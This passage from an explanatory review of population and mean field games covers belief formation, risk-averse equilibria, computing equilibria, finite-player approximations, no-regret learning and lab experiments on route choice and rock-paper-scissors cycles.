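The drawback is that a modeller can now assume almost any belief, and the results may depend heavily on the choice. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, recalls the market with which John Muth introduced rational expectations in 1961. Producers decide how much to make one period in advance. If they expect a high price, they make more, and the actual price is low. Suppose that prices are measured relative to their long-run average, that the actual price is always −2 times the expected price, and that the actual price starts at 1.

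If producers expect the last price to repeat, prices run 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with ever larger swings. If they expect the average of all past prices, prices run 1, −2, 1, 0 and then stay at their long-run average. The producers optimise equally well in both cases and differ only in how they forecast.

To limit the choice, Moll proposes three criteria:

- Beliefs should make the agents' problem easier to solve. This excludes theories in which agents first work out the rational forecast and then distort it.
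- They should fit the evidence on what people expect. Surveys find large disagreements, for instance, so a model in which everyone shares one forecast is suspect.
- They should respond to what happens in the model. In a stable environment they should come close to the truth, and they should change when policy changes.

The last criterion answers an objection that the economist Robert Lucas raised in 1976. If a planner widens route A but the model keeps drivers' forecasts fixed at the old travel times, the model will underestimate how many drivers switch. In Muth's market, the criterion also rules out expecting the last price to repeat, because that forecast gets worse every period.

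Learning is the most natural way to meet it. In Moll and Ryzhik's simplest version, agents expect the price to stay at the average of all past prices. This estimate p̂ follows

dp̂/dt = (p − p̂)/t,

where p is the actual price. New observations count for less as experience accumulates. If the travel time on A changes permanently after 100 days, drivers need another 100 days to close half the gap between their estimate and the truth. An estimate that closes the gap at a constant rate of 10% per day gets halfway in about a week, but it also reacts more to temporary disturbances. In richer versions, agents estimate how prices change over time, and different agents can hold different beliefs. The model then tracks the joint distribution of states and beliefs.

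These proposals are still incomplete. Moll gives criteria for a replacement for rational expectations but does not propose a specific one, and Moll and Ryzhik set out the equations for learning without analysing whether beliefs converge. They argue more convincingly against the master equation as a description of households than for any particular alternative, which would need evidence on how people forecast.

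### Caution about the starting point

A standard mean field policy also assumes a known starting distribution. In *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) study agents who know only that the population starts from distribution k with probability Γₖ. The agents can't observe the population later, so they must use one policy for every possible starting distribution.

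Each start leads to its own population path, and gives an agent the value Vₖ. At each time and in each state, she chooses her action probabilities to minimise

(1/τ) ln Σₖ Γₖ exp(−τVₖ) − η × entropy,

where τ here measures risk aversion. When τ is close to zero, the first term is minus the average value. When τ is very large, only the worst start matters. The formula also describes an agent who imagines an opponent choosing the start, where the opponent pays a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, the policy is optimal in this sense for a set of population paths, one for each start, and produces those paths when everyone follows it.

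In one of the paper's examples, a population is free of disease with probability 0.99 and has some infections with probability 0.01. Suppose going out costs nothing in the first case and 10 in the second, while staying at home always costs 0.5. The average cost of going out is 0.1. With τ = 0.2, an agent treats the gamble as a sure cost of 0.31 and still goes out. With τ = 0.3, she treats it as a sure cost of 0.58 and stays at home, if we leave out the entropy term.

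Jeloka and colleagues tested the idea in seven simulated games. Their main measure is how much a policy changes when agents respond once more to the population paths it produces, using the risk-averse objective. It is zero for their own equilibrium by definition, so it can't show that caution pays. Average returns are more informative, and most of them barely differed:

| Game | Risk-averse policy | Policy for the average over starts | Policies for a single start |
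|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −22.17 | −22.14 | −22.20 to −22.00 |
| Congestion | −3.294 | −3.293 | −3.295 to −3.290 |
| Beach | 0.065 | −0.052 | −0.245 to 0.063 |

The risk of planning for the wrong start is clearest in the beach game, where the policy with the return of −0.245 was designed for everyone starting in the same place. But the other four single-start policies did about as well as the risk-averse one. These averages don't isolate unfavourable starts, where a cautious policy should help most.

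### How to compute the equilibria

The simplest algorithm is fixed-point iteration. It starts with random choice and repeats the procedure from the previous section, computing the population path from the policy and then a new policy from that path, until the policy stops changing.

For the original commuters, who make a single choice, each round replaces the share x with 1/(1 + exp(−(8 − 10x)/η)). At a noise level of η = 10, the share goes from 50% to 57.4%, 55.6% and 56.1%, and soon settles at 56.0%. At η = 1, it goes from 50% to 95%, then to 18%, and eventually alternates between 99.9% and 12%. The quantal response equilibrium at 71% still exists, but the algorithm doesn't converge to it.

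Noise helps because it makes choices less sensitive to payoffs. Changing x by a small amount changes the next x by at most 2.5/η times as much. If η is above 2.5, each round brings any two starting guesses closer together, so they converge to the same point. Mathematicians call such a procedure a contraction.

The same argument works for a whole mean field game. A change in the policy changes the population path by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and a change in the path changes the values by at most another fixed multiple. The effect of the values on the next policy is inversely proportional to η, so a large enough η makes the product of the three multiples less than one. Eich and colleagues use this argument for all three of their equilibria, and Jeloka and colleagues extend it to risk-averse agents. The required noise can be high because the first two multiples tend to grow with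 the length of the game.

Fictitious play avoids the jumps by having agents respond to a running average of past population paths instead of the latest one. If the average keeps a weight of 0.95 on the past, the commuters' deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 15% per round at a noise level of 1, where plain iteration fails. At a noise level of 10, it shrinks by only 6% per round, compared with 75% under plain iteration. The inertia of real drivers has a similar effect to averaging, since only a few of them reconsider on any day.

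The simulations of Eich and colleagues show the same trade-off. At a noise level of 1, plain iteration quickly solved the epidemic and the random game but failed in rock-paper-scissors, while fictitious play solved all three more slowly. Their convergence proof covers an idealised continuous-time version of fictitious play for entropy-regularised equilibria. It requires monotone rewards and assumes that the population doesn't affect how an agent moves between states. This assumption fails in the epidemic and rock-paper-scissors, but fictitious play still solved both.

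Short horizons add computation because each new plan is a separate equilibrium problem. In a ten-step game where agents looked five steps ahead, Eich and colleagues had to solve six such problems. Each took about 1,000 rounds when they were solved one after another. Solving them in parallel, with each problem's starting point constantly updated from the one before, took slightly more than 1,000 rounds in total.

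### Noise for people and noise for computers

In this literature, the noise level η can describe how often people err or make an equilibrium easier to compute. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the reasons for choosing a value of η differ.

If η describes people, a researcher should estimate it from their behaviour rather than raise it to make her algorithm converge. For the commuters, raising η from 1 to 10 makes plain iteration converge, but it also moves the predicted share on A from 71% to 56%, because the model now describes commuters whose choices are noisier. If the estimated η is too low for plain iteration, she needs another algorithm, such as fictitious play.

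If η is used only to help computation, the target is the equilibrium without noise, and any noise left at the end causes error. In an entropy-regularised equilibrium with n actions, the bound of η ln n given earlier for logit equilibria applies to each step, so over T steps an agent could gain at most ηT ln n by switching to a better policy. A researcher can lower η in stages, starting each calculation from the previous solution, until this bound or the measured gain from switching is small enough.

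Jeloka and colleagues use one parameter, η, both as the agents' degree of bounded rationality and as a tuning parameter of their algorithm, and they can't guarantee convergence without it. In the congestion game they set η to 15. An action worth one unit more than another is then only 7% more likely to be chosen, while an agent's total reward over the whole game averages about −3.3. Agents who choose this randomly behave almost alike whatever they are trying to maximise, which probably explains why the returns in that game were so similar. Jeloka and colleagues also set risk aversion to 1/η in every game, so the agents with the noisiest choices were also the least cautious. Separating the effects of caution and noise would require varying the two independently.

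## How do these models relate to the game theory of finitely many players?

Population games and mean field games treat one agent's effect on everyone else as zero. In a town of 1,000 drivers, one driver changes the travel time on route A by a hundredth of a minute, and a game with 1,000 players includes this effect. These models are therefore useful for real populations only if their equilibria are close to those of a game with finitely many players.

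### One player among N

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 commuters are on route A. Both routes take 20 minutes, so a driver on A gains nothing by switching to B. A driver who switches from B to A becomes the 801st on that route, and the trip takes 20.01 minutes. The population equilibrium is therefore also an exact Nash equilibrium of the finite game.

In a mean field game everyone follows the same policy, which here is to take A with probability 0.8. A driver who takes A then expects 800.2 cars on it, including her own, so her trip takes 20.002 minutes on average. By always taking B, she would save about a tenth of a second per trip. The shared policy is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium rather than an exact one, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. This concept suits players who ignore very small gains. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean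 Field Games*, trace it to Radner, who wanted to model approximate rationality in markets with few firms.

In the general argument, the actual shares differ from the equilibrium shares by chance, typically by about 1/√N, and by at most another 1/N when one agent deviates. If payoffs never change by more than L times the change in the shares, these differences change payoffs by about L/√N. An agent facing the exact equilibrium shares could gain nothing by deviating, so in the finite game she can gain only about 2L/√N.

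The commuters do better than this because travel time rises linearly with the share of drivers on a road, so the time lost on busy days cancels the time saved on quiet ones. Suppose instead that A took 20 minutes with up to 80% of drivers on it, and 10(x − 0.8) minutes longer when the share x was higher. Busy days would then lengthen the trip, but quiet days wouldn't shorten it. A driver could gain about 1.3/√N minutes by changing strategy, or 2.4 seconds in the same town.

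When agents have their own states, one agent's deviation can also affect the others later. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a short proof for games in which agents' movements between states don't depend on the population. The other agents then move exactly as they would have without the deviation, so the proof only has to compare rewards. In other games, the proof must also bound how much a small disturbance can grow over time. Grassi covers games that never end, with discounted rewards. The approximation of the population's path holds only over a fixed period, but rewards after that period count for little.

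### How fast the error shrinks

According to Djete and Touzi, the original work on mean field games by Huang, Malhamé and Caines had already found a possible gain of order 1/√N. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) gives explicit bounds for games played in steps. With finitely many states and actions, the error is again of order 1/√N. If d ≥ 3 continuous numbers describe an agent's state and action, the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes four times as many players in the finite case and 64 times as many when d is 6.

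These bounds require that rewards be limited, and that rewards and movements change at a limited rate with the population and with an agent's own state and action. With continuous states, similar states must also lead to similar choices. Even then, Cont and Hu bound only the average gain across players, so one player in a thousand could gain a lot while the average stays tiny. Djete and Touzi prove that the largest gain in the population also vanishes, though their theorem doesn't say how fast. Under their weaker conditions, the guarantee doesn't cover players with extreme starting states, but the excluded states become more extreme as N grows.

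Faster rates are possible in some games. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) finds a gain of order 1/n in a trading game with n players. The result applies when every player starts from a zero position, and doesn't extend to play after someone has departed from equilibrium.

A larger population doesn't remove every error. Cont and Hu also let players differ, sort them into groups and treat the players within each group as identical. Larger groups reduce the random error but leave out more of the differences between players. If a model treats cars and lorries as one group, the resulting error remains however many vehicles there are.

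### When one player matters

The argument fails if payoffs jump. Suppose the council opens a gate on route A only if at least one driver has registered to use the route, and the trip on A takes 30 minutes when the gate is closed. In the population game, everyone using B is an equilibrium, because A would take 30 minutes and a single agent's choice doesn't change that. In a real town, a single driver who registers gets the gate opened and saves almost 8 minutes, whether the town has a thousand drivers or a million.

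Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, measure the largest effect that one player's action can have on another's payoff. If a player's payoff changes by a quarter when one more person goes out, this influence is at least 1/4 in a population of any size. If payoffs never change faster than M per unit of the population share, the influence is at most ε once there are more than M/ε + 1 players. For the commuters M is 10, so about 1,000 drivers are enough to keep the influence to at most a hundredth of a minute. The same M has to work for every number of players N, because shares move in steps in any single finite game, so some M always works there.

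### Do exact equilibria approach the large-population ones?

The converse is harder to establish. It holds for the commuters because, if no one randomises, a finite town is in equilibrium when the number of cars on A is 0.8N or one fewer, and both shares approach 0.8 as N grows.

The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game has no exact counterpart in a finite population unless the agents randomise, as the earlier example of 30 agents showed. The same split of the population is still an ε-Nash equilibrium, because none of the N agents can gain more than 2/(N − 1) by switching.

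Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, write that in general, sequences of N-player equilibria have limits that are mean field equilibria or random mixtures of them, but some mean field equilibria are never such limits. In the games they study, each player is penalized for effort and for distance from a target that depends on everyone's average position. The mean field game can have several equilibria, but with enough players the finite game has exactly one, provided players' plans respond to random disturbances and not to each other's moves.

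As N grows, the average path in this one equilibrium approaches a path that minimises a potential. This rules out the mean field equilibria that don't minimise it. Almost every starting average has only one minimising path. In symmetric examples with two, the population follows each with probability one half. The disturbances don't quite cancel in a finite population, and the little randomness that remains is enough to select an equilibrium.

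Finite-player equilibria can also move farther from the large-population equilibrium as the number of players grows. Graber (2025), in *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field games*, gives a family of examples. In one, each player starts at 0 and moves to a position y, paying y²/2 plus y times the average of the others' cubed positions. Her best position is minus that average. In the mean field game, everyone stays at 0. But ten players can also be in equilibrium with five at 3 and five at −3. A player at 3 sees four others at 3 and five at −3, so the average of the cubes is −27/9 = −3 and her best position is 3. With 82 players, the same construction gives positions of 9 and −9, and the distance from 0 keeps growing as players are added. Each player's average leaves out her own position, and cubing gives distant players so much influence that this omission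 still matters in a huge population.

Conditions that exclude such cases can also give a rate of convergence. *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control* (2026) bounds the squared distance between the players' equilibrium controls and those of the mean field game.

### A continuum of players

Schmeidler's games start with a continuum of players, so they don't need the limit. Nobody has to randomise if payoffs depend on the others only through an average. For example, 80% of drivers can take A every day instead of each driver taking it with probability 0.8. The average is the same, so there is still no driver who would gain by switching.

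With finitely many players, the required share of players may not be a whole number of people, which leaves a small error. Gradwohl and Kalai review results showing that approximate equilibria in which no player randomises exist whenever no player has much influence on another, even if it matters which player takes which action.

A continuum allows every player to have different preferences, but Laurière and colleagues point out that even defining a continuum of independent random events takes special mathematics. Mean field games avoid this problem by tracking one representative agent and a distribution, which works because agents with the same state are interchangeable.

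### Does the order of moves matter?

In small games, it often matters whether players move simultaneously or take turns and see earlier choices. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proved that this matters much less in large games. In his example, each player chooses between computers I and M, and is equally likely to prefer either. She gets 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of other players who make the same choice as her. If all players choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for each to choose her favourite.

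This fails with two players who move in turn, because the second would rather match the first than get her favourite. In a large population, a player who likes I would regret choosing it only if more than 5/9 of the others chose M, which has a probability of about 14% with 100 others and 0.02% with 1,000. Seeing a few early choices has little effect on her decision, since she expects the remaining players to split evenly.

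Kalai proved that every equilibrium of such a game remains an approximate equilibrium if players move in any order, watch each other, talk or revise their choices. The probability that any player can ever gain more than a small amount by deviating falls exponentially with the number of players. The theorem assumes finitely many types and actions, independent types, and payoffs that depend continuously on the distribution of types and actions.

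In Kalai's counterexample, one player is an expert and everyone else wants to match the expert's choice. If all move at once, the others can only guess, but if they see the expert's choice first, they will copy it, however many players there are. Correlated types cause a similar problem. Gradwohl and Kalai imagine that two-thirds of people, on average, know whether tonight's television is good and stay home if it is. The rest know only that it might be good, so whatever they decide, they will often regret it when they see how many people are out.

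Robustness in this sense is different from stability. The theorem also covers the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, which populations leave under the usual revision rules. With a million agents, chance typically gives one strategy a payoff advantage of about 0.001. Kalai's players would ignore such a small gain, but under best response every revising agent acts on it, and the advantage then grows. The same state can be robust in large-game theory and unstable in an evolutionary model because the two assume different reactions to small incentives.

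### Threats in a crowd

When the same people play repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. The commuters' average trip would be shortest, at 18.4 minutes, if only 40% took A, and they could agree to take turns so that this happens every day. A driver who takes A on the wrong day saves 4 minutes. If everyone then returned to the ordinary equilibrium for good, she would lose 1.6 minutes a day, so the threat works if all future days together matter to her at least 2.5 times as much as today.

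This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the town, because it assumes that people notice a single extra car. Suppose instead that they see only a traffic count with a typical error of 1% of the population. In a town of 1,000, one person's cheating raises the probability of punishment by at most 4 percentage points, so the punishment has to cause a loss of at least 100 minutes, which is 63 days of losses. In a city of 100,000, it has to equal at least 6,250 days of losses, or about 17 years, and false alarms make cooperation even harder.

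Green in 1980 and Sabourian in 1990 proved general versions of this result. Threats become ineffective as the population grows if players observe only a noisy aggregate, respond to it without jumps, and don't become more patient as their number grows. Players then do nearly as well by considering only their current payoff. This supports one simplification that Mailath identifies in evolutionary models, that agents ignore their influence on opponents' future play.

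Anonymity alone does not rule out cooperation among finitely many players. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that strangers who meet in random pairs can sustain cooperation if each victim of cheating starts to cheat too. Cheating then spreads until it reaches the player who started it. This takes longer in a larger population, so players must be more patient. If players can be identified, as drivers can when cameras record number plates, ordinary punishments aimed at the cheat work too.

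### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, a player assumes that others will act as they have on average so far, and chooses the best reply. After t rounds, each new observation moves the average by 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the latest choice. If all players share the same beliefs, those beliefs change in the same way as the mix of strategies in a population where a share 1/(t + 1) of agents switches to the best reply each round. Beliefs therefore follow the path of the best response dynamic, but ever more slowly. In rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts twice what a win adds, beliefs cycle around the Shapley triangle, and each circuit takes eight times as long as the last.

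Players' actions can differ greatly from their beliefs. If all commuters respond to the same average of the past shares of drivers on A, they all take A when that average is below 80% and all take B otherwise. The average converges to the equilibrium, but on four days out of five everyone takes A and needs 22 minutes. The average trip takes 21.6 minutes, while a driver who always took B would need only 20. These swings don't occur if only a few drivers revise their choice each day.

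### No-regret learning

A player's regret is how much more she would have earned in total by always choosing the single best option. A learning rule has no regret if her average regret over time tends to zero or becomes negative, whatever the payoffs. The drivers in the previous example have a regret of 1.6 minutes a day.

If all players learn without regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a random device picks a combination of actions, and no player would gain by committing to one action before the draw. This result follows almost immediately from the definition of no regret, which is that no fixed action would have done better against the other players' past actions. An ordinary correlated equilibrium is more demanding, because players must also be willing to follow the device after learning which action it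 picked for them.

For the commuters, this prediction is as precise as Nash equilibrium. In any strictly contractive game with equilibrium x*, the fixed mixture x* earns more than the population average in every state other than x*, so the population has regret in the long run unless it spends almost all its time near x*. The prediction is much weaker in standard rock-paper-scissors. There, a population can circle the equilibrium forever under the replicator dynamic and have no regret, because both the population and any fixed strategy earn zero on average over time.

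Abdelraouf and colleagues used passivity to connect these ideas. They treat the population's payoff minus that of a fixed mixture as the supplied "energy". If a rule can never release more energy than it has stored, its total regret can't exceed the energy stored at the start. The replicator dynamic has such a bound because the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. Total regret for not playing the strategy is therefore at most −ln xᵢ(0), where xᵢ(0) is its initial share. If two strategies start with equal shares, total regret is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however long the population plays. Finite regret of this kind guarantees convergence in strictly contractive games.

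Three other standard rules also lack the property. In the earlier test with one constant and one swinging option, the average payoff was 0.374 under Brown–von Neumann–Nash, 0.36 under logit choice, and 0.467 under target projection, which moves the shares towards the population state nearest to the sum of the current shares and payoffs. Smith's rule averaged about 0.45. All four fell short of the 0.5 available from the constant option, so their regret grows without limit.

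The test is weak evidence of how well these rules do in a game, because its payoffs swing forever regardless of what the population does, whereas in a contractive game they settle down as the population does. The low score for logit choice also reflects a noise level of 1, which is high for payoffs in this range. Finite regret can also fail when payoffs are smoothed. When Abdelraouf and colleagues gave the replicator dynamic smoothed payoffs and two options that swung in opposite directions, its average payoff was −0.106, although either option alone would have averaged zero.

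### Choosing a method

| Method | What players must know | What it predicts | When it is the better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium with N players | The game and the others' strategies | A strategy for each player | A few players with real influence on each other |
| Population game | Usually a few current payoffs | The path of the shares, and sometimes where it ends | Many players who adjust by simple rules |
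| Mean field game | The payoffs and the population's future path | A policy and a population path | Many players who plan and whose circumstances change |
| Continuum game | Their own payoffs and the average choice | Who chooses what, without randomising | Many players with different preferences, when only equilibrium matters |
| Repeated game | Past behaviour and how others will react to it | Often many outcomes, including cooperation | Players who meet again and can detect cheating |
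| Fictitious play | The payoff function and the record of past choices | The path of beliefs | A few players with long memories, or computing an equilibrium |
| No-regret learning | Usually the past payoffs of all their options | Joint play close to a coarse correlated equilibrium | Programs that must cope with unknown and changing payoffs |

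## What do experiments and field data show?

Many population models predict the same equilibria as ordinary game theory, and also predict whether the share of people using each strategy rises or falls, whether swings die out, and which equilibrium the population reaches. Laboratory experiments can test these predictions because the researcher sets the payoffs and decides what people see. But laboratory populations usually have between 6 and 20 members, so chance matters much more than it does among a town's drivers.

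### Cycles in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had 88 students play versions of rock-paper-scissors in groups of eight, for three minutes at a time. Each student's payoff depended on the group's average choice. Students chose a strategy by clicking on a corner of a triangle, or a mixture by clicking elsewhere on it. Colours on the triangle showed how much each choice would currently earn.

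Every version had the same equilibrium, with half the group playing scissors, a quarter rock and a quarter paper. In the stable version, a win earned 30 or 60 points more than a tie and a loss earned 6 or 12 points less, which makes the game strictly contractive. The unstable version swapped the sizes of wins and losses. Under best response, a population should settle at the equilibrium in the stable version and approach the Shapley triangle in the unstable one.

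Some students moved slowly towards the point they had clicked, taking 10 seconds to go from one corner to another, and others moved instantly. In two further treatments, all eight students chose at the same time every nine seconds. The direction index in the table is 1 if every circuit went the predicted way and 0 if equally many went each way. The last two columns give the average squared distance from equilibrium.

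| How students moved | Direction, stable | Direction, unstable | Distance, stable | Distance, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Instantly | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Every 9 seconds, mixtures allowed | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Every 9 seconds, single strategies only | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

Play cycled in the predicted direction in every unstable treatment. When the experimenters reversed which strategy beats which, the cycles reversed too. In continuous time, the average squared distance was about three times as large with unstable payoffs as with stable ones.

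The swings were smaller than the Shapley triangle, whose average squared distance is 0.187. They also did not grow towards the edge of the triangle of possible states, although the replicator dynamic predicts that they would. Logit choice with a noise level of roughly 2 to 5 points fits their size better. With stable payoffs, the swings usually shrank from one period to the next but never died out as the theory predicts. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps too large for the continuous-time equations.

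Chance explains much of the last row. If eight people each independently picked one strategy with the equilibrium probabilities, the average squared distance would be 0.078. With stable payoffs it was 0.093, so the group behaved almost as if its members were choosing at random with those probabilities. In an earlier experiment by Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, also with groups of eight, the distance from equilibrium was about what chance would produce, except when players gained only a tenth as much from a win as they lost from a defeat.

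Averages over time hide most of this. On the Shapley triangle, the average is 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors, and players earn 51.1 points, compared with 48 in equilibrium. In the four unstable treatments in the table, paper's average share was between 28% and 34%, and payoffs averaged 49.1 to 50.7. These figures fit the triangle better than the Nash equilibrium, but someone who saw only the averages would think the Nash equilibrium was a good approximation.

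### Two explanations for the same cycles

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles when students chose simultaneously with stable payoffs. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the method for counting circuits and finds significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments.

Experiments with random pairs also support the existence of weak cycles. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, observed persistent cycles in twelve groups of six players and could reproduce them with logit choice in discrete time. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, reported a larger experiment in which 360 students, in 60 groups of six, met in random pairs for 300 rounds. The groups cycled again, but the researchers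 explained these cycles differently.

In the new model, a player's next choice depends only on whether she has just won, tied or lost, so she doesn't need to know what the rest of the group is doing. *The Rock--Paper--Scissors Game* (2019) points out that such a group can cycle even if no individual prefers to switch in one direction, as long as the chance of keeping a strategy differs between wins, ties and losses.

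Suppose players keep their strategy with probability 0.6 after a win, 0.4 after a tie and 0.2 after a loss, and otherwise switch to either alternative with equal probability. If 60% play rock and 20% play each of the others, paper players win most often and scissors players lose most often, so paper players are the most likely to keep their strategy. The expected shares in the next round are 36% rock, 34% paper and 30% scissors, so paper moves ahead of scissors, as in the usual cycle.

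So logit choice and conditional responses lead to similar group behaviour, although players need different information to use them. Researchers can distinguish them only by following individuals, for example by checking whether a player's choice still depends on the group's last shares after controlling for her own last result. The conditional-response model also has six free parameters, and it doesn't explain where their values come from or how they change as people learn.

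### One population or two

In the Hawk–Dove game described earlier, an even mixture of escalating and displaying is stable in a single population but unstable in two populations that meet only each other. If one population escalates slightly more than half the time, members of the other do better to display, which makes escalating even more attractive to the first. One population should end up always escalating and the other always displaying.

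Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this by having the same people play for the same payoffs and changing only whom they were matched with. Players earned money continuously over 120 seconds. In a single population, play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. With two populations, it moved clearly towards the unequal equilibrium, in which one side earns far more than the other.

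This is strong evidence for the population approach, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the two-player game and the payoff table alone can't predict the difference. It also shows that people will drift into a very unequal arrangement that nobody planned, although the abstract theory doesn't predict which side will benefit.

Members of real groups often meet both each other and outsiders. Suppose a fraction k of encounters are with the other population, and the first population escalates slightly more than half the time while the second escalates slightly less. If k is above ½, members of the first population meet escalation less than half the time, so they escalate even more. If k is below ½, they have reason to escalate less, and the difference between the populations disappears. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann tested such mixtures in a continuous-time experiment, and their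 data largely confirmed the theory.

### Do costly mistakes happen less often?

The equilibrium that survives in the long run depends on how people make mistakes. Under logit choice, people are assumed to make mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more. Coordination experiments only partly support this assumption.

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) had 260 people, in groups of 20, choose between red and blue for 150 rounds. In the first of their two experiments, the participants formed a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. A participant earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing her own favourite. Favourite colours alternated around the ring. Participants saw only their neighbours' last choices.

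In the two experiments combined, 96% of choices were best responses to the previous round. Departures were rarer when they lowered the player's payoff more. The estimated noise level was about 0.67 payoff units. At that level, people make a mistake that lowers their payoff by one unit about 18% of the time, and one that lowers it by three units about 1% of the time.

These few mistakes determined the outcome for the group. If everyone begins with her favourite colour and never errs, nobody has a reason to change. But with a bonus of one unit, a participant who leaves her favourite loses only one unit, and two nearby participants who do so together can start a chain of best responses that switches the whole ring to one colour. In all three sessions with this bonus, the group soon agreed on a single colour. With a bonus of three units, such mistakes are rarer and don't spread, and in all three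 sessions the colours stayed mixed. The model without errors described 96% of individual choices correctly but failed to predict the agreement on a single colour under the one-unit bonus.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, also found that 96% of decisions were best responses and that people made fewer errors when errors reduced their payoffs more. Some people erred more than others, and error rates varied with recent payoffs, as they would if people were learning by trial and error. The two papers share an author and a type of game, and may share data, so they may not be independent confirmations.

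In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions, each with 20 people in two groups playing 200 rounds. Everyone gained by matching as many others as possible, but group A preferred to match on action a and group B on action b. More than 92% of choices were best responses. How often people made errors depended on the payoff of the best response but not on the payoff of the action they took by mistake. Under logit choice, error rates depend on both payoffs, but no session showed both effects at statistically significant levels.

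Lim and Neary's test is weaker than it looks. In their game, for a given group and a given best action, the payoff from a mistake always falls in fixed proportion as the payoff from the best response rises. The regressions can separate the effects of the two payoffs only by comparing situations that also differ in other ways. In two of their three games, the pooled data show no clear effect of either payoff.

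Their evidence about who departs from the best response, and when, is more convincing. In the first game, members of group B did so 21% of the time when the best response was a, the action they liked less, and 9% of the time when it was b. Members of group A did so 2% of the time when it was a and 16% of the time when it was b. People who had just departed from the best response did so again about half the time, while people who had not did so 3 to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some said they wanted to signal unhappiness with the current outcome. They were trying to influence later play, so their choices were neither myopic nor mistakes.

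Both experiments also made myopic behaviour more likely. Mäs and Helbing withheld the information people would need to follow other rules. Lim and Neary showed only the last round's results and, after the first ten rounds, allowed ten seconds for each choice. The high shares of best responses therefore show that people respond myopically when they can do little else. This finding may not apply to drivers who can think over a week of journeys.

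### Which equilibrium do groups choose?

Every group in Lim and Neary's experiment crossed at least five times between regions in which best responses lead to different equilibria. The group that crossed most often did so 27 times in 200 rounds. This is unsurprising with 20 people, because nine departures were enough to leave some of the equilibria. Crossings in such games become far rarer as the population grows, so their frequency here is weak evidence about large populations.

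The evidence on which equilibrium players reach is mixed. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in 1990 that when everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, groups above a certain size consistently ended at the inferior, risk-dominant equilibrium. But in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players coordinated on the equilibrium with the highest payoff even though it was not risk-dominant. Their reactions when someone departed from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance. The games differ, and coordination is especially hard in Van Huyck's because one person's low effort can lower everyone's payoff.

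The noise in people's choices may depend on the payoffs they are used to. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games at random, from a narrow range for some games and a wide range for others. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow, as they would if they focused their limited attention on the payoff differences they expected. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. A noise level estimated from one set of games may therefore be wrong for another, even if the same people play both.

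### Commuters in the laboratory

In *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour*, Selten and colleagues (2007) tested a situation very close to the commuting example. Groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With m people on the main road and s on the side road, a trip took 6 + 2m units of time on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and both trips take 30 units.

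In 12 sessions, the average numbers on the two roads were very close to 12 and 6, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end. If each person had chosen the main road independently with probability two-thirds, the number on it would have had a standard deviation of 2, so some fluctuation is normal in such a small group. Traffic counts alone can't distinguish people who are still adjusting from people who randomise in the equilibrium proportions.

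The participants all chose at once, and in that case strong reactions can lead to cycles or chaos. If everyone had switched to whichever road was faster in the last round, all 18 would have moved back and forth together, and each road would have averaged nine people. The averages were actually 12 and 6, so this did not happen. Some people left a road after a slow trip, but others stayed, apparently because they expected the rest to leave. These opposite reactions partly cancel out, like those of the groups with opposite habits in the minority game. People who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

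Selten and colleagues also varied the feedback. In half the sessions people learned only their own travel time, and in the other half they learned the times on both roads. When people saw both times, fluctuations were smaller and people changed roads less often. The extra information seems to have saved them from trying a road just to learn its travel time, though in other settings a shared signal can make everyone react together.

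Traffic can settle near equilibrium and still be inefficient. In 2009, Rapoport and colleagues tested Braess's paradox, in which a new link in a road network makes every trip longer because all drivers have a reason to use it. As players gained experience, they converged to the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply, as the theory of potential games predicts.

### A lottery with tens of thousands of entries

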